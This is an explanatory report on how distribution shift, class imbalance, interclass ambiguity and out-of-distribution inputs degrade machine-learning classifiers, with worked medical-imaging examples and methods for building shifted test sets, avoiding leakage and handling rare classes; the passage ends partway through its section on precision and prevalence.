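# Distribution shift, class imbalance, ambiguous classes and out-of-distribution inputs: how they make machine-learning models fail and how to test for them before release

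## What a test score promises, and four ways the data can break the promise

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or diseased or healthy for an X-ray. In machine learning, instead of writing the rules by hand, developers collect examples and label each with its correct class. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a model to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model and every claim about how well it works therefore depend on those examples.

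Developers usually divide their examples into three sets, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) describe in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters and the validation set to monitor progress and catch overfitting, which is when a model fits the training examples so closely that it fails on others. They hold back the test set until training ends. A model could score well on its training examples by memorising them, so its score on examples it hasn't seen is fairer. But Castro and colleagues warn that reusing the test set during development can produce unrealistic estimates.

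### The assumption behind a held-out score

Let x stand for an input and y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two. Suppose the training and test examples come from P, while the cases that the model will meet in use come from a deployment distribution Q(x, y). Let L be a loss, a number that measures how bad a given mistake is. The test score is an average over n held-out cases:

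(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model. As n grows, this average settles on the expected loss under P. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call the average over a sample the empirical risk and the expected value the true risk. A hospital that buys the model cares about something else, the expected loss under Q. If Q equals P, the two expected losses are the same number and the test score estimates both. If Q differs from P they may still agree by luck, but nothing in the test makes them agree.

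### An X-ray model and its measures

Take a model that screens chest X-rays for a lung disease. It has a recall of 90%, meaning that it finds 90% of the patients who have the disease, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly clears 95% of those who do not. On a test set of 1,000 patients, 100 of them diseased, it produces this confusion matrix:

| | Model flags disease | Model clears patient | Total |
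|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall comes from the top row and is 90 out of 100. Precision, the share of the model's alarms that are correct, comes from the first column and is 90 out of 135, or 67%. One alarm in three is false, and that share grows where the disease is rarer. Accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is 94.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that declares every patient healthy would reach 90%.

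These figures are subject to sampling error. With 100 diseased patients in the test set, the standard error of the recall is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or three percentage points, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Testing more patients from P narrows that range but does not reduce a gap between P and Q.

The model gives each patient a score and flags those who score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also causes more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The matrix limits the values it can take. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. In 90 × 855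 = 76,950 of them, only the diseased patient was flagged, so the model must have ranked the pair correctly. In 10 × 45 = 450, only the healthy patient was flagged, so the ranking must be wrong. The AUROC therefore lies between 0.855 and 0.995, and calculating it exactly requires the individual scores.

Calibration is how closely a model's scores, read as probabilities, match how often the outcome occurs. If the model gives 200 patients a 30% chance of disease and about 60 of them have it, it is well calibrated at that level. Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes the stated risks all too low.

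### Three types of shift from two factorisations

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution. To sort such differences, researchers split the joint distribution into factors, which, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out, they can do in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y)

The first line describes drawing an input and then a label given that input, while the second describes drawing a class and then an input typical of that class. Changing one factor on a line while holding the other fixed gives the standard types of distribution shift.

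In covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the right label for a given input does not: Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y|x) = P(y|x). MIT's lecture *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on native English speakers and then released to everyone who speaks English. Such a shift can do harm because real models are better on some inputs than on others, so their overall performance depends on the mix. Suppose the X-ray model finds 95% of diseased patients on images from a fixed machine and 70% on images from a portable one. If 80% of the diseased patients in the test set were imaged on the fixed machine, recall is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%. On an intensive-care ward with the proportions reversed, it is 75%, though neither the model nor the disease has changed.

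Label shift starts from the second factorisation. The classes change in frequency while the inputs within each class look the same as before: Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x|y) = P(x|y). Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, describes a spam filter trained on half spam and half ordinary mail, then installed where only 10% of messages are spam. Other names for label shift are prior probability shift, target shift and, in medicine, prevalence shift, prevalence being the share of cases that belong to a class. Recall and specificity survive a pure label shift, because each concerns the members of a single class. The probabilities do not. By Bayes' rule,

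Q(y|x) ∝ P(y|x) × Q(y)/P(y)

so the right probability for one and the same X-ray changes with prevalence. At a prevalence of 10% the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 9. An image that brings them to even odds, a 50% chance, has multiplied them by nine. Where prevalence is 1% the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the same image brings them only to 9 to 99, a chance of one in twelve.

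The label-shift formula mistakenly appears with P(y|x) fixed both in Raschka and in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024). That version describes a covariate shift that happens to change the class frequencies. In their procedure, however, Roschewitz and colleagues resample images class by class, as the correct formula requires.

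Concept shift changes the relation between input and label, so the same input should now get a different answer (Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x)). In the strict textbook definition, P(x) stays the same. The MIT lecture gives the hypothetical example of a shop that trained a model before the pandemic to recommend purchases from browsing history. In March 2020, people who watched travel videos still watched them but had stopped buying plane tickets. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that classes that depend on a frame of reference are also prone to concept shift. A "high" income is an obvious candidate. For the X-ray model, a new clinical definition of the disease would cause concept shift. Unlabelled data cannot reveal the size of a concept shift, because the change is in the labels.

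Which assumption fits a task depends partly on what causes what. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label could have come out differently if somebody had digitally edited the image beforehand. The edit could have changed a label based on a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, but not one based on a laboratory test of the patient's tissue. In the laboratory case, it makes more sense to think of the disease as producing the image, which is the setting for label shift. Some outside knowledge of this kind seems unavoidable. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone are not enough to distinguish label shift from covariate shift. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Roschewitz and colleagues note that a light recalibration of a model's outputs often corrects for a prevalence shift, but may badly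 damage calibration if the real cause was a change of scanner.

### Real shifts are mixtures

The pure types are idealisations, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) reports criticism that neither covariate shift nor label shift alone suffices for common tasks. The paper studies a type that covers both, in which the ratio Q(x, y)/P(x, y) is a function of the input multiplied by a function of the label. If the function of the label equals one everywhere, this is covariate shift; if the function of the input does, it is label shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes the training distribution as a weighted sum of group distributions, Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y), and subpopulation shift, a change in the mix of groups, as a change of the weights from αᵢ to βᵢ.

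*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 172 pairs of distributions from eight datasets of tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). Changes in P(y|x) were the most common type of shift, although most research on shift has concentrated on covariate shift. Tables may be a special case, because a row with a person's age, job and postcode leaves out much of what decides the label, and what it leaves out can vary from one place to the next. A clear photograph of a dog leaves out less. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume covariate shift merely because it is the easiest type to handle.

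Medical data can shift in several ways at once. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that a model from Duke University performed worse on data from two other sources. In the Duke test data, 36 of 78 cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a collection from iCAD. Emory's patients were younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. The paper describes all five types of shift that Castro and colleagues list for medical imaging as relevant to its setting, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them alone.

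Mixtures can also create spurious correlations, in which a feature predicts the label in the training data but not in other conditions. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly younger men, for use on ordinary clinical scanners with a different range of ages. Because scan quality and patient population differ together, the model may learn that image quality predicts the risk of cancer. A held-out test set from the same source contains the same correlation, so a model that relies on it gets a better score.

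### Rare classes, ambiguous classes and unfamiliar inputs

Class imbalance means that some classes have far fewer examples than others. It can exist without any shift. If fraud makes up 0.2% of card transactions, as in the MIT lecture's example, then a faithful sample contains 0.2% fraud, and a program that never reports fraud is 99.8% accurate. That score is correct but nearly useless, because the program catches no fraud. Developers can rebalance the training data by adding rare cases, which sometimes helps the model learn them, but Castro and colleagues point out that rebalancing itself creates a prevalence shift.

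Interclass ambiguity means that inputs from different classes look so alike that the available data cannot reliably separate them. This, too, can occur when P and Q are identical. Suppose that among X-rays with a certain faint shadow, 60% come from diseased patients and 40% from healthy ones. The best possible classifier labels them all diseased and is wrong 40% of the time. More X-rays of the same kind will not lower that error rate, though a sharper image or a blood test might. Older theory often excluded this problem by assuming that each input has exactly one correct label. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) instead lets the label vary at random for a given x, which allows for mislabelled cases and for causes that the input does not record.

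An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution; data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID). The term OOD covers two situations that require opposite responses. Tamang and colleagues illustrate them with a model trained to tell dogs from cats. If the input is a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, one of the model's classes is correct, and the model should predict it. If the input is a fox, neither class is correct, but an ordinary classifier must still divide its probability between dog and cat. The model should instead decline to answer, which requires a separate score of how unfamiliar the input is. For the X-ray model, an image from a new make of scanner is like the dog in the raincoat, and a misfiled image of a knee is like the fox. Tamang and colleagues classify unseen classes as concept shift. This report treats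 the two separately, because the arrival of foxes doesn't change the relation between dogs and the label "dog".

Unfamiliar inputs also make the definitions of shift hard to apply. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region of inputs where it places any probability. Chen and Xia show that P(y|x) is arbitrary outside the training support, because the training distribution puts no cases there to fix the label probabilities. Comparing Q(y|x) with P(y|x) in that region is therefore meaningless. In the MIT lecture's example of extreme covariate shift, a digit reader is trained on Arabic numerals and tested on Roman ones. "IV" means four by human convention, which the reader cannot learn from any number of Arabic numerals. Chen and Xia repair the definition by matching training inputs with deployment inputs, mostly near neighbours, at the least total cost, and then averaging the difference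 between the label distributions of each matched pair. They can estimate this average from labelled samples, but they have to decide what counts as near.

A change of proportions and a departure from the support can look much alike in practice. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated both with image quality. The source data mixed images of adequate, good and excellent quality. In one simulation the deployment data contained only adequate images, and in another it contained only images of insufficient quality, which the source data lacked. Developers could have foreseen the first problem by measuring performance separately for each quality grade in their existing test images, but they had no images of insufficient quality to test for the second.

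### In what sense these are failures of data quality

People often blame all four problems on bad data. The fullest attempt to define bad data in medicine is METRIC, a framework that Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) present in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*. They screened 5,408 studies, kept 120, and extracted 461 terms for aspects of data quality, which they reduced to 15 dimensions in five clusters: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. The framework covers all four problems. Class imbalance appears as "target class balance", under representativeness. Ambiguity falls under several entries, including noisy labels (two radiologists draw different outlines around the same organ) and granularity (a CT scan is too coarse to show the tumour). Distribution drift belongs to consistency, while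 values that do not fit the expected distribution, such as a patient aged over 150, count as outliers.

In *Metric Hub*, Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) rearranged the framework into 26 dimensions and assigned 60 measurements to those that can be quantified. They tried some of the measurements on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 heart recordings. One of these, the Hill number, gives the effective number of groups in a dataset. For sex, it was 2.00 in the full collection and 1.47, or 1/(0.8² + 0.2²), in a subset of 4,000 men and 1,000 women. The completeness of the recordings stayed at 100% throughout. The measurements therefore respond to the right things, but Becker and colleagues don't yet have thresholds for good and bad values, and they doubt that any fixed thresholds would be valid for every use.

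*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* describes dataset shift as a mismatch between the people whose data went into the model and the population that is supposed to benefit. Shift therefore depends on where the model will be used, whereas a duplicate record or a patient listed with kidney stones and no kidneys is a defect in any setting. The 1,000 X-rays in the confusion matrix, one in ten from a diseased patient, may be an excellent test set for the hospital that collected them. Even with no errors in the data, the same X-rays have the wrong disease prevalence, and probably the wrong stage of disease, for a screening programme that invites people with no symptoms.

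The quality of a dataset depends on what the model is for. Schwabe and colleagues designed METRIC for cases where that purpose is known, and some of their examples show that cleaner data can suit a purpose less well. For example, a model trained on low-noise measurements may fail in a clinic where the measurements are noisy. *A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records* defines data quality as the degree to which data meet the requirements of their intended use. According to Becker and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires the datasets behind high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their intended purpose. An auditor who receives only the data file can look for duplicates, gaps and contradictions. To judge whether the data are representative, the auditor also needs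 a description of who will use the model, on which patients and with what equipment.

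## Choosing test data: new places, later dates and altered inputs

A random split gives the test set the same hospitals, machines and dates as the training set, so its score doesn't measure how the model performs when these change. To measure that, testers list how the data in use will differ from the training data, choose a split that reproduces each difference, remove leakage between the training and test sets, and finalize the test set before anyone sees a score.

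Suppose the X-ray model was trained on images from fixed machines at three hospitals between 2019 and 2023, and a fourth hospital will use it from 2026, often with portable machines. The new images will differ from the training images in at least three ways: place, date and equipment. The existing data vary in place and date, so the tester can hold some back to test those differences, for instance by training on two hospitals and testing on the third. The data contain no images from portable machines, so the tester must collect or simulate some.

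| Test set | What it can reveal | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Overfitting to the training examples | Almost nothing | Any change between training and use |
| Split by site or person | Reliance on traits of particular hospitals, cameras or people | The held-out sites' data, which can't be used for training | Changes that affect all the existing sites alike |
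| Split by date | Drift over the period the data cover | The newest data, and reliable dates | Changes after the last date |
| Fresh collection | Dependence on how someone gathered the original test set | New cases and new labels | Flaws that the new collection shares with the old |
| Altered inputs | The effect of one known change at a chosen strength | Little, because the labels carry over | Changes that nobody thought to simulate |

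### One patient on both sides of the split

Leakage means that information about the test cases reaches the model during development. For example, a developer might have five X-rays from each of 200 patients and randomly assign 80% of the 1,000 images to the training set and the rest to the test set. A patient with an image in the test set is absent from the training set only if the other four images also landed in the test set. The chance of that is about 0.2⁴, or one in 625, so nearly every patient in the test set is also in the training set.

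X-rays show ribs, old fractures and pacemakers as well as disease, so a model tested on patients from its training data can learn to recognise them and repeat their labels. If it is right about 80% of new patients, but recognises half the patients in the test set and gets all of those right, it scores 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%. At a new hospital, where all the patients are new to it, it scores 80%. Putting all of each patient's images in either the training set or the test set prevents this overestimate.

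*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a widely used benchmark, has a milder form of the problem. It contains ten datasets in which the test cases come from different hospitals, cameras, countries, users or periods than the training cases, or in which the score depends on the worst-served group. The hospital dataset holds about 450,000 small patches from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to tell whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. The patches for checking performance at familiar hospitals come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so a high score on them partly reflects familiarity with those slides. Koh and colleagues call these patches a validation set and provide no matching test set, because in practice nobody would have labels for only a random sample of a slide's patches. *Evidence Field for Histopathology*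 (2026) uses the same collection but puts no patient in more than one of its training, validation and internal test sets.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe two less obvious ways that test data can influence a model before the final test. Many developers now download a model that has already been pretrained on a large general dataset, which may include the test images. A developer may also compare several candidate models on the shifted test set and keep the best one, which turns the test set into development data.

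### New hospitals and new cameras

Koh and colleagues trained their tumour model on three of the five hospitals, used the fourth to choose settings, and tested on the fifth. Half the patches in each set contained tumour, so guessing would score 50%. Over ten training runs, accuracy averaged 93.2% on validation patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the standard training with the same type of network and reported accuracy of 96.6% on the training hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% on the other two. This confirms the original result but doesn't show how well the best current pathology models would do.

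The ten original runs differed only in their random seed, yet their accuracies at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A developer could not have used results from the familiar hospitals to tell which runs would do best at the fifth. Testers should therefore test the exact model that will be deployed, because a retrained copy may behave differently at a new site.

The 23-point gap is not typical of a change of hospital. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive, and the shared slides raise the familiar-hospital score. The split alone also doesn't show what caused the gap. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) notes that three of the hospitals share a type of scanner while the other two each use a different one, so changing hospital can also mean changing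 scanner. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes most of the variation to how each laboratory stains its tissue.

A lower score may also mean that the new cases are harder for any model. Koh and colleagues describe a program that finds heads of wheat in photographs, trained in Europe and tested in North America. If the wheat grows more densely in the test fields, the score would fall even for a program trained there. The fair comparison keeps the test cases fixed and changes the training data. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The model's unfamiliarity with that hospital therefore accounted for roughly 12 percentage points of lost accuracy, and probably more, since one slide is a small sample of a hospital's slides.

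The camera-trap dataset in WILDS contains photographs of 182 species from 323 motion-triggered wildlife cameras. Each camera has its own background, lighting and mix of animals, so a model can learn to associate a species with a particular background. Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to the training and test sets at random, so it is reasonable to assume that the two groups are about equally difficult. They measured performance by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and weights all species equally. It fell from 47.0 on familiar cameras to 31.0 on new ones. Accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, because common animals and empty frames dominate it, so a tester who relied on accuracy alone would have missed most of the decline.

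WILDS is evidence that shifts can do serious harm, but it doesn't show how often they do, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large drops in performance. Their appendix describes shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including changes of location in a driving dataset and changes of user and date in Yelp reviews. A model may therefore perform well at a held-out site, but the fourth and fifth hospitals show why testing at one site is not enough. External validation, which tests a finished model at places that supplied none of its data, belongs among the final checks before release.

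### Later dates

Splitting data by date means training a model on older cases and testing it on newer ones, as happens in use. One WILDS dataset splits satellite images of 62 types of building and land use this way. The training images date from before 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2015 and the test images from 2016 onwards. In the world region where the model trained on the older images did worst, its accuracy on the test images was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% for a model trained partly on images from the test period.

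For tabular data, a random split can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) observed that many academic datasets have no timestamps, so they can only be split randomly. They assembled eight datasets from industrial uses, such as predicting delivery times and loan defaults, and split them by date. The ranking of methods changed, with simple neural networks and gradient-boosted decision trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) performing best. More elaborate methods were less effective than academic benchmarks had suggested.

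Splitting data by date can still leak later information into training. A bank's database may hold a customer's current address and income rather than those on the day of the loan application, so the tester has to rebuild each record as it stood when the prediction was due. Recent records may also lack reliable labels. If a loan counts as a default only after twelve months of missed payments, the last year of loans can't be labelled reliably yet. A single cut-off date tests the model on only one later period. Repeating the test with several cut-offs shows whether a drop in performance is limited to one unusual period or grows as the model ages.

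### Collecting the test set again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to measure how much scores change on a new test set built to match the original. ImageNet is a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes that computer-vision researchers had used as a benchmark for almost ten years. The team repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs with similar upload dates from the same site, Flickr, and paying online workers to pick out those that showed a given object. For each class, they then chose ten images whose selection frequencies (the share of workers who picked each image) matched those of the original test images.

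Models lost about 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the resulting 10,000 images, now known as ImageNetV2. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while sampling error was only about one point. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of models barely changed. If the drop came from years of tuning models on the old set, the most recent models, which had been tuned the most, should have gained least on the new images. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse could still have contributed equally to every model's drop, but researchers had not been misled about which models were better.

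The selection of images turned out to matter far more. Recht and colleagues built two further test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

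The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, which is as large as the gap between the most and least accurate of the study's neural networks that came after AlexNet. AlexNet began the field's rapid progress in 2012.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. About ten workers had judged each image, so each selection frequency was a noisy estimate. They compare the problem to matching fair coins with trick coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will show ten heads and "match" the trick coins, but it will still land tails half the time on later flips. In the same way, some less clear Flickr images scored high by chance and were matched with clearer ImageNet images.

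A simple model in the same paper shows how large the effect can be. If n workers rate each image and selection frequencies in the raw pool follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the new test set has the intended quality and the rest resembles the raw pool. With ten workers and α = β = 2, 4/14 of the new test set, or 29%, resembles the raw pool. When Engstrom and colleagues collected judgements from 40 new workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from images that people were also less sure about. A tester who matches new cases to old ones on a noisy rating should have different people rate them again afterwards.

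The gap has since narrowed but not closed. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a large image model from Meta, reports 88.4% accuracy on the original images and 81.4% on ImageNetV2. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to 2019 models would predict 77.9% on ImageNetV2, although 88.4% lies beyond the range of their data.

The 14-point spread is a strong reason to choose the test set before looking at results. A tester who sees a poor score might go through the errors and discard images that seem unclear. Each removal may be defensible, but together they can turn a failing score into a passing one. The tester should therefore write down in advance which cases count, how many are needed (particularly for rare classes), who labels them, what justifies an exclusion, and which measure and threshold will apply. If the data later prove to have a real fault, such as a batch of swapped labels, the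 tester can correct it for every model and report the scores from before and after the correction.

### Altering the inputs

Altering existing test images takes much less work than collecting new ones. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, published by Hendrycks and Dietterich in 2019, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths each. The object in each picture stays the same, so the original label still applies. Any loss of accuracy must come from the corruption, because the model is tested on the same pictures with and without it.

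Error scores have fallen a great deal since then. Hendrycks and Dietterich's summary score sets AlexNet's errors at 100, and ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 76.7. *DINOv3* reports an ImageNet-C error of 19.6 for its model and 24.1 for the predecessor. Particular corruptions can still reduce the accuracy of models with very broad training. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that links images to text, on ImageNet without training it further for the task. A frosted-glass effect lowered its accuracy by 9.4%.

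Success on altered images may not carry over to real changes. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which training on artificially blurred images helped with naturally blurry photographs. They also cite models that withstood corruption but not a change of dataset, and a technique that made models more robust on a standard image collection but consistently less so on satellite images. For the X-ray model, added noise and lower contrast could imitate a portable machine, but not the sicker patients who need one. Strong alterations can also make labels wrong, because enough blur will erase a faint shadow from an image still labelled "diseased". A radiologist should look at a sample of the altered images to confirm that the disease is still visible.

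### Holding out one property at a time

Real shifts change several things at once, as with the hospitals and their scanners, while artificial ones may be unrealistic. As a compromise, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, resampled two WILDS datasets so that they could set how strongly the hospital or region predicted the label in the training data. This let them adjust the size of the shift while still using real images.

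*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to programs that predict where road users will move. It uses about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. One function scores or groups the scenes by a chosen property, and another reserves the extreme scenes for testing. The property can be how dangerous the scene is for the recording vehicle, how unusual the road layout is, or how many road users in the scene have no influence on the vehicle. About 70% of the scenes are used for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Because all the scenes come from one collection, recording format and quality stay the same, and the chosen property should be the only difference between the training and test scenes.

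The error is the distance between the predicted and the actual end of a path, using the best of six predictions. With a random split, it was on average 0.6% higher on the test scenes than on the validation scenes. It was 11% higher when the test set held the most dangerous scenes, 13% higher with unusual road layouts and 21% higher with many background road users. Of these three test sets, the dangerous scenes had the smallest increase in distance error but the largest increase, 26%, in the rate at which predicted paths came too close to another road user.

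The control is less complete than the design suggests. In the background test, Navarro and colleagues also delete the background road users from the test scenes, so the test combines a held-out property with an alteration. Their simplest model receives only the vehicle's own past path, so the deletion cannot affect its input, yet its error rose by 12%. The vehicle itself probably moves differently in crowded scenes. The control works better for road layouts. The same model's error fell by 5% on the unusual layouts, mostly long straight roads, while the errors of the four larger models rose by 8% to 37%. Those scenes were not harder in general, so unfamiliarity is the likelier cause of the rise. Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per split and attribute all the differences to the shift. The variation between the tumour model's ten runs is a reason to repeat the training before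 trusting the smaller differences.

### Test sets that share the training set's flaws

A test set can come from a new place and still contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. Suppose that hospitals X-ray 80% of diseased patients but only 20% of healthy ones on portable machines, because the sickest patients cannot leave their beds. A model that predicts disease whenever the X-ray comes from a portable machine has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 80%. It will score the same at any other hospital that uses portable machines at these rates, so a test at a new hospital will appear to confirm that the model works.

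Shi and colleagues showed how completely a model can depend on such a cue. Each of their training images joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with 0 always beside a car and 1 always beside a plane. When they broke the pairing, a conventionally trained network identified 97.7% of the digits but only 51.5% of the photographs, about the rate of guessing, even after they retrained its last layer on unpaired images. A test that changed the lighting or style of the pictures but kept the pairs would not have revealed this failure.

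Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined whether commonly used shifted test sets can detect a model's reliance on shortcuts. They studied ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase in an accompanying text. Earlier research had found that such models take shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question, or the first name in the text when the question begins with "Who". For each shortcut, the researchers split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, and measured reliance as the drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. They then ranked the models by reliance and compared this with the models' ranking on five other question-answering datasets.

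They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was between 0.75 and 0.87 for TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA, but 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions. SQuAD's own validation set, which has no shift, reached 0.70. Ten models form 45 pairs, and reversing one pair moves τ by about 0.04, so the better shifted sets beat SQuAD only slightly, while SearchQA and Natural Questions are much more clearly worse. Even a set with good overall agreement can mislead a buyer who picks the top-ranked model. T5-Large came first on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, yet it lost an average of 4.65% of its accuracy where shortcuts failed, compared with 3.61% for the model least reliant on shortcuts.

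Part of the reason is that the datasets share their shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on each of the other datasets, and every model relied to some extent on the shortcuts known from SQuAD. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on them about five times as strongly as the model trained on SQuAD. But shared shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was also the best test of the five. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and Natural Questions mostly measure how well a model handles their unusual text formats.

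A tester can apply the same method to the X-ray model by listing the cues that might stand in for disease, then testing on cases where each cue suggests the wrong diagnosis, such as diseased patients on fixed machines and healthy ones on portable machines. A model that only detects the machine would get all of these wrong. If such cases are scarce, the tester can collect more or resample the test set until the cue no longer predicts the label. It also helps to report results on each shifted test set separately. In the question-answering study, the average over all five sets agreed less well with shortcut reliance than TriviaQA alone did. All of this depends on knowing the shortcut beforehand. Štefánik and colleagues chose question answering because its shortcuts are the best documented, but even there they found only seven types in earlier work.

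## Rare classes: measuring a model when one class is uncommon

A test set can mislead when few of its patients have the disease, even if it comes from the right hospital and year. Suppose we move the X-ray model from a clinic where 10% of patients are diseased to a screening programme where 1% are. A program that labels everyone healthy would then be 99% accurate, while the model, with 90% recall and 95% specificity, would be only 95% accurate.

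A better measure solves that problem. Rarity can also make a class hard to learn, which needs different remedies. Developers who confuse the two problems may alter the training data to fix a bad score and end up with a worse model.

### How rarity affects learning

*Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) describes two difficulties in learning from data with a few common classes and many rare ones. The model has few examples of each rare class to generalise from, and training favours the common classes.

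The number of rare-class examples matters more than their percentage. One per cent of 2,500 patients is 25, too few to show all the forms a disease can take, but one per cent of a million is 10,000. *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning* (2012) uses the term absolute rarity for a shortage in the number itself. The best remedy is to collect more examples, because copying or reweighting the same 25 patients adds no information about a form of the disease that none of them has.

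Models favour the common class because training minimises a loss summed over all the examples. At 1% prevalence, 99 of every 100 terms in that sum come from healthy patients. Neural networks usually learn from small random batches, and a batch of 32 X-rays has a 72% chance (0.99³²) of containing no diseased patient. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) notes that when one class is rare, C4.5, a standard decision-tree algorithm, often prunes its tree to a single node that assigns every case to the common class.

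A model that never predicts the rare class may still have learned well. The blog post *Horses or Zebras?* (2025) argues that a model should predict the common class almost everywhere when almost every case belongs to it. If an X-ray raises a patient's chance of disease from 1% to 30%, "healthy" is still the more likely answer. The 30% is valuable information, which is lost only when the software converts it into a label at the default threshold of 50%.

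*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations with 1% prevalence. The model was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of an outcome. At a threshold of 50%, its median recall was 0%, although the simulated data allowed an AUROC of about 0.75. A developer should therefore check whether the scores rank patients well before changing how the model learns.

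### Precision depends on prevalence

Let π be the prevalence, r the recall and s the specificity. Diseased patients whom the model flags make up a share rπ of everyone tested, and healthy patients whom it flags make up (1 − s)(1 − π). Precision is therefore:

precision = rπ / (rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

Among 100,000 people at 1% prevalence, 1,000 have the disease and the model finds 900 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 healthy people, which adds 4,950 false alarms. Precision is therefore 900 out of 5,850, or 15%. With the same detection and false alarm rates, precision would be 67% at 10% prevalence and 1.8% at 0.1% prevalence.

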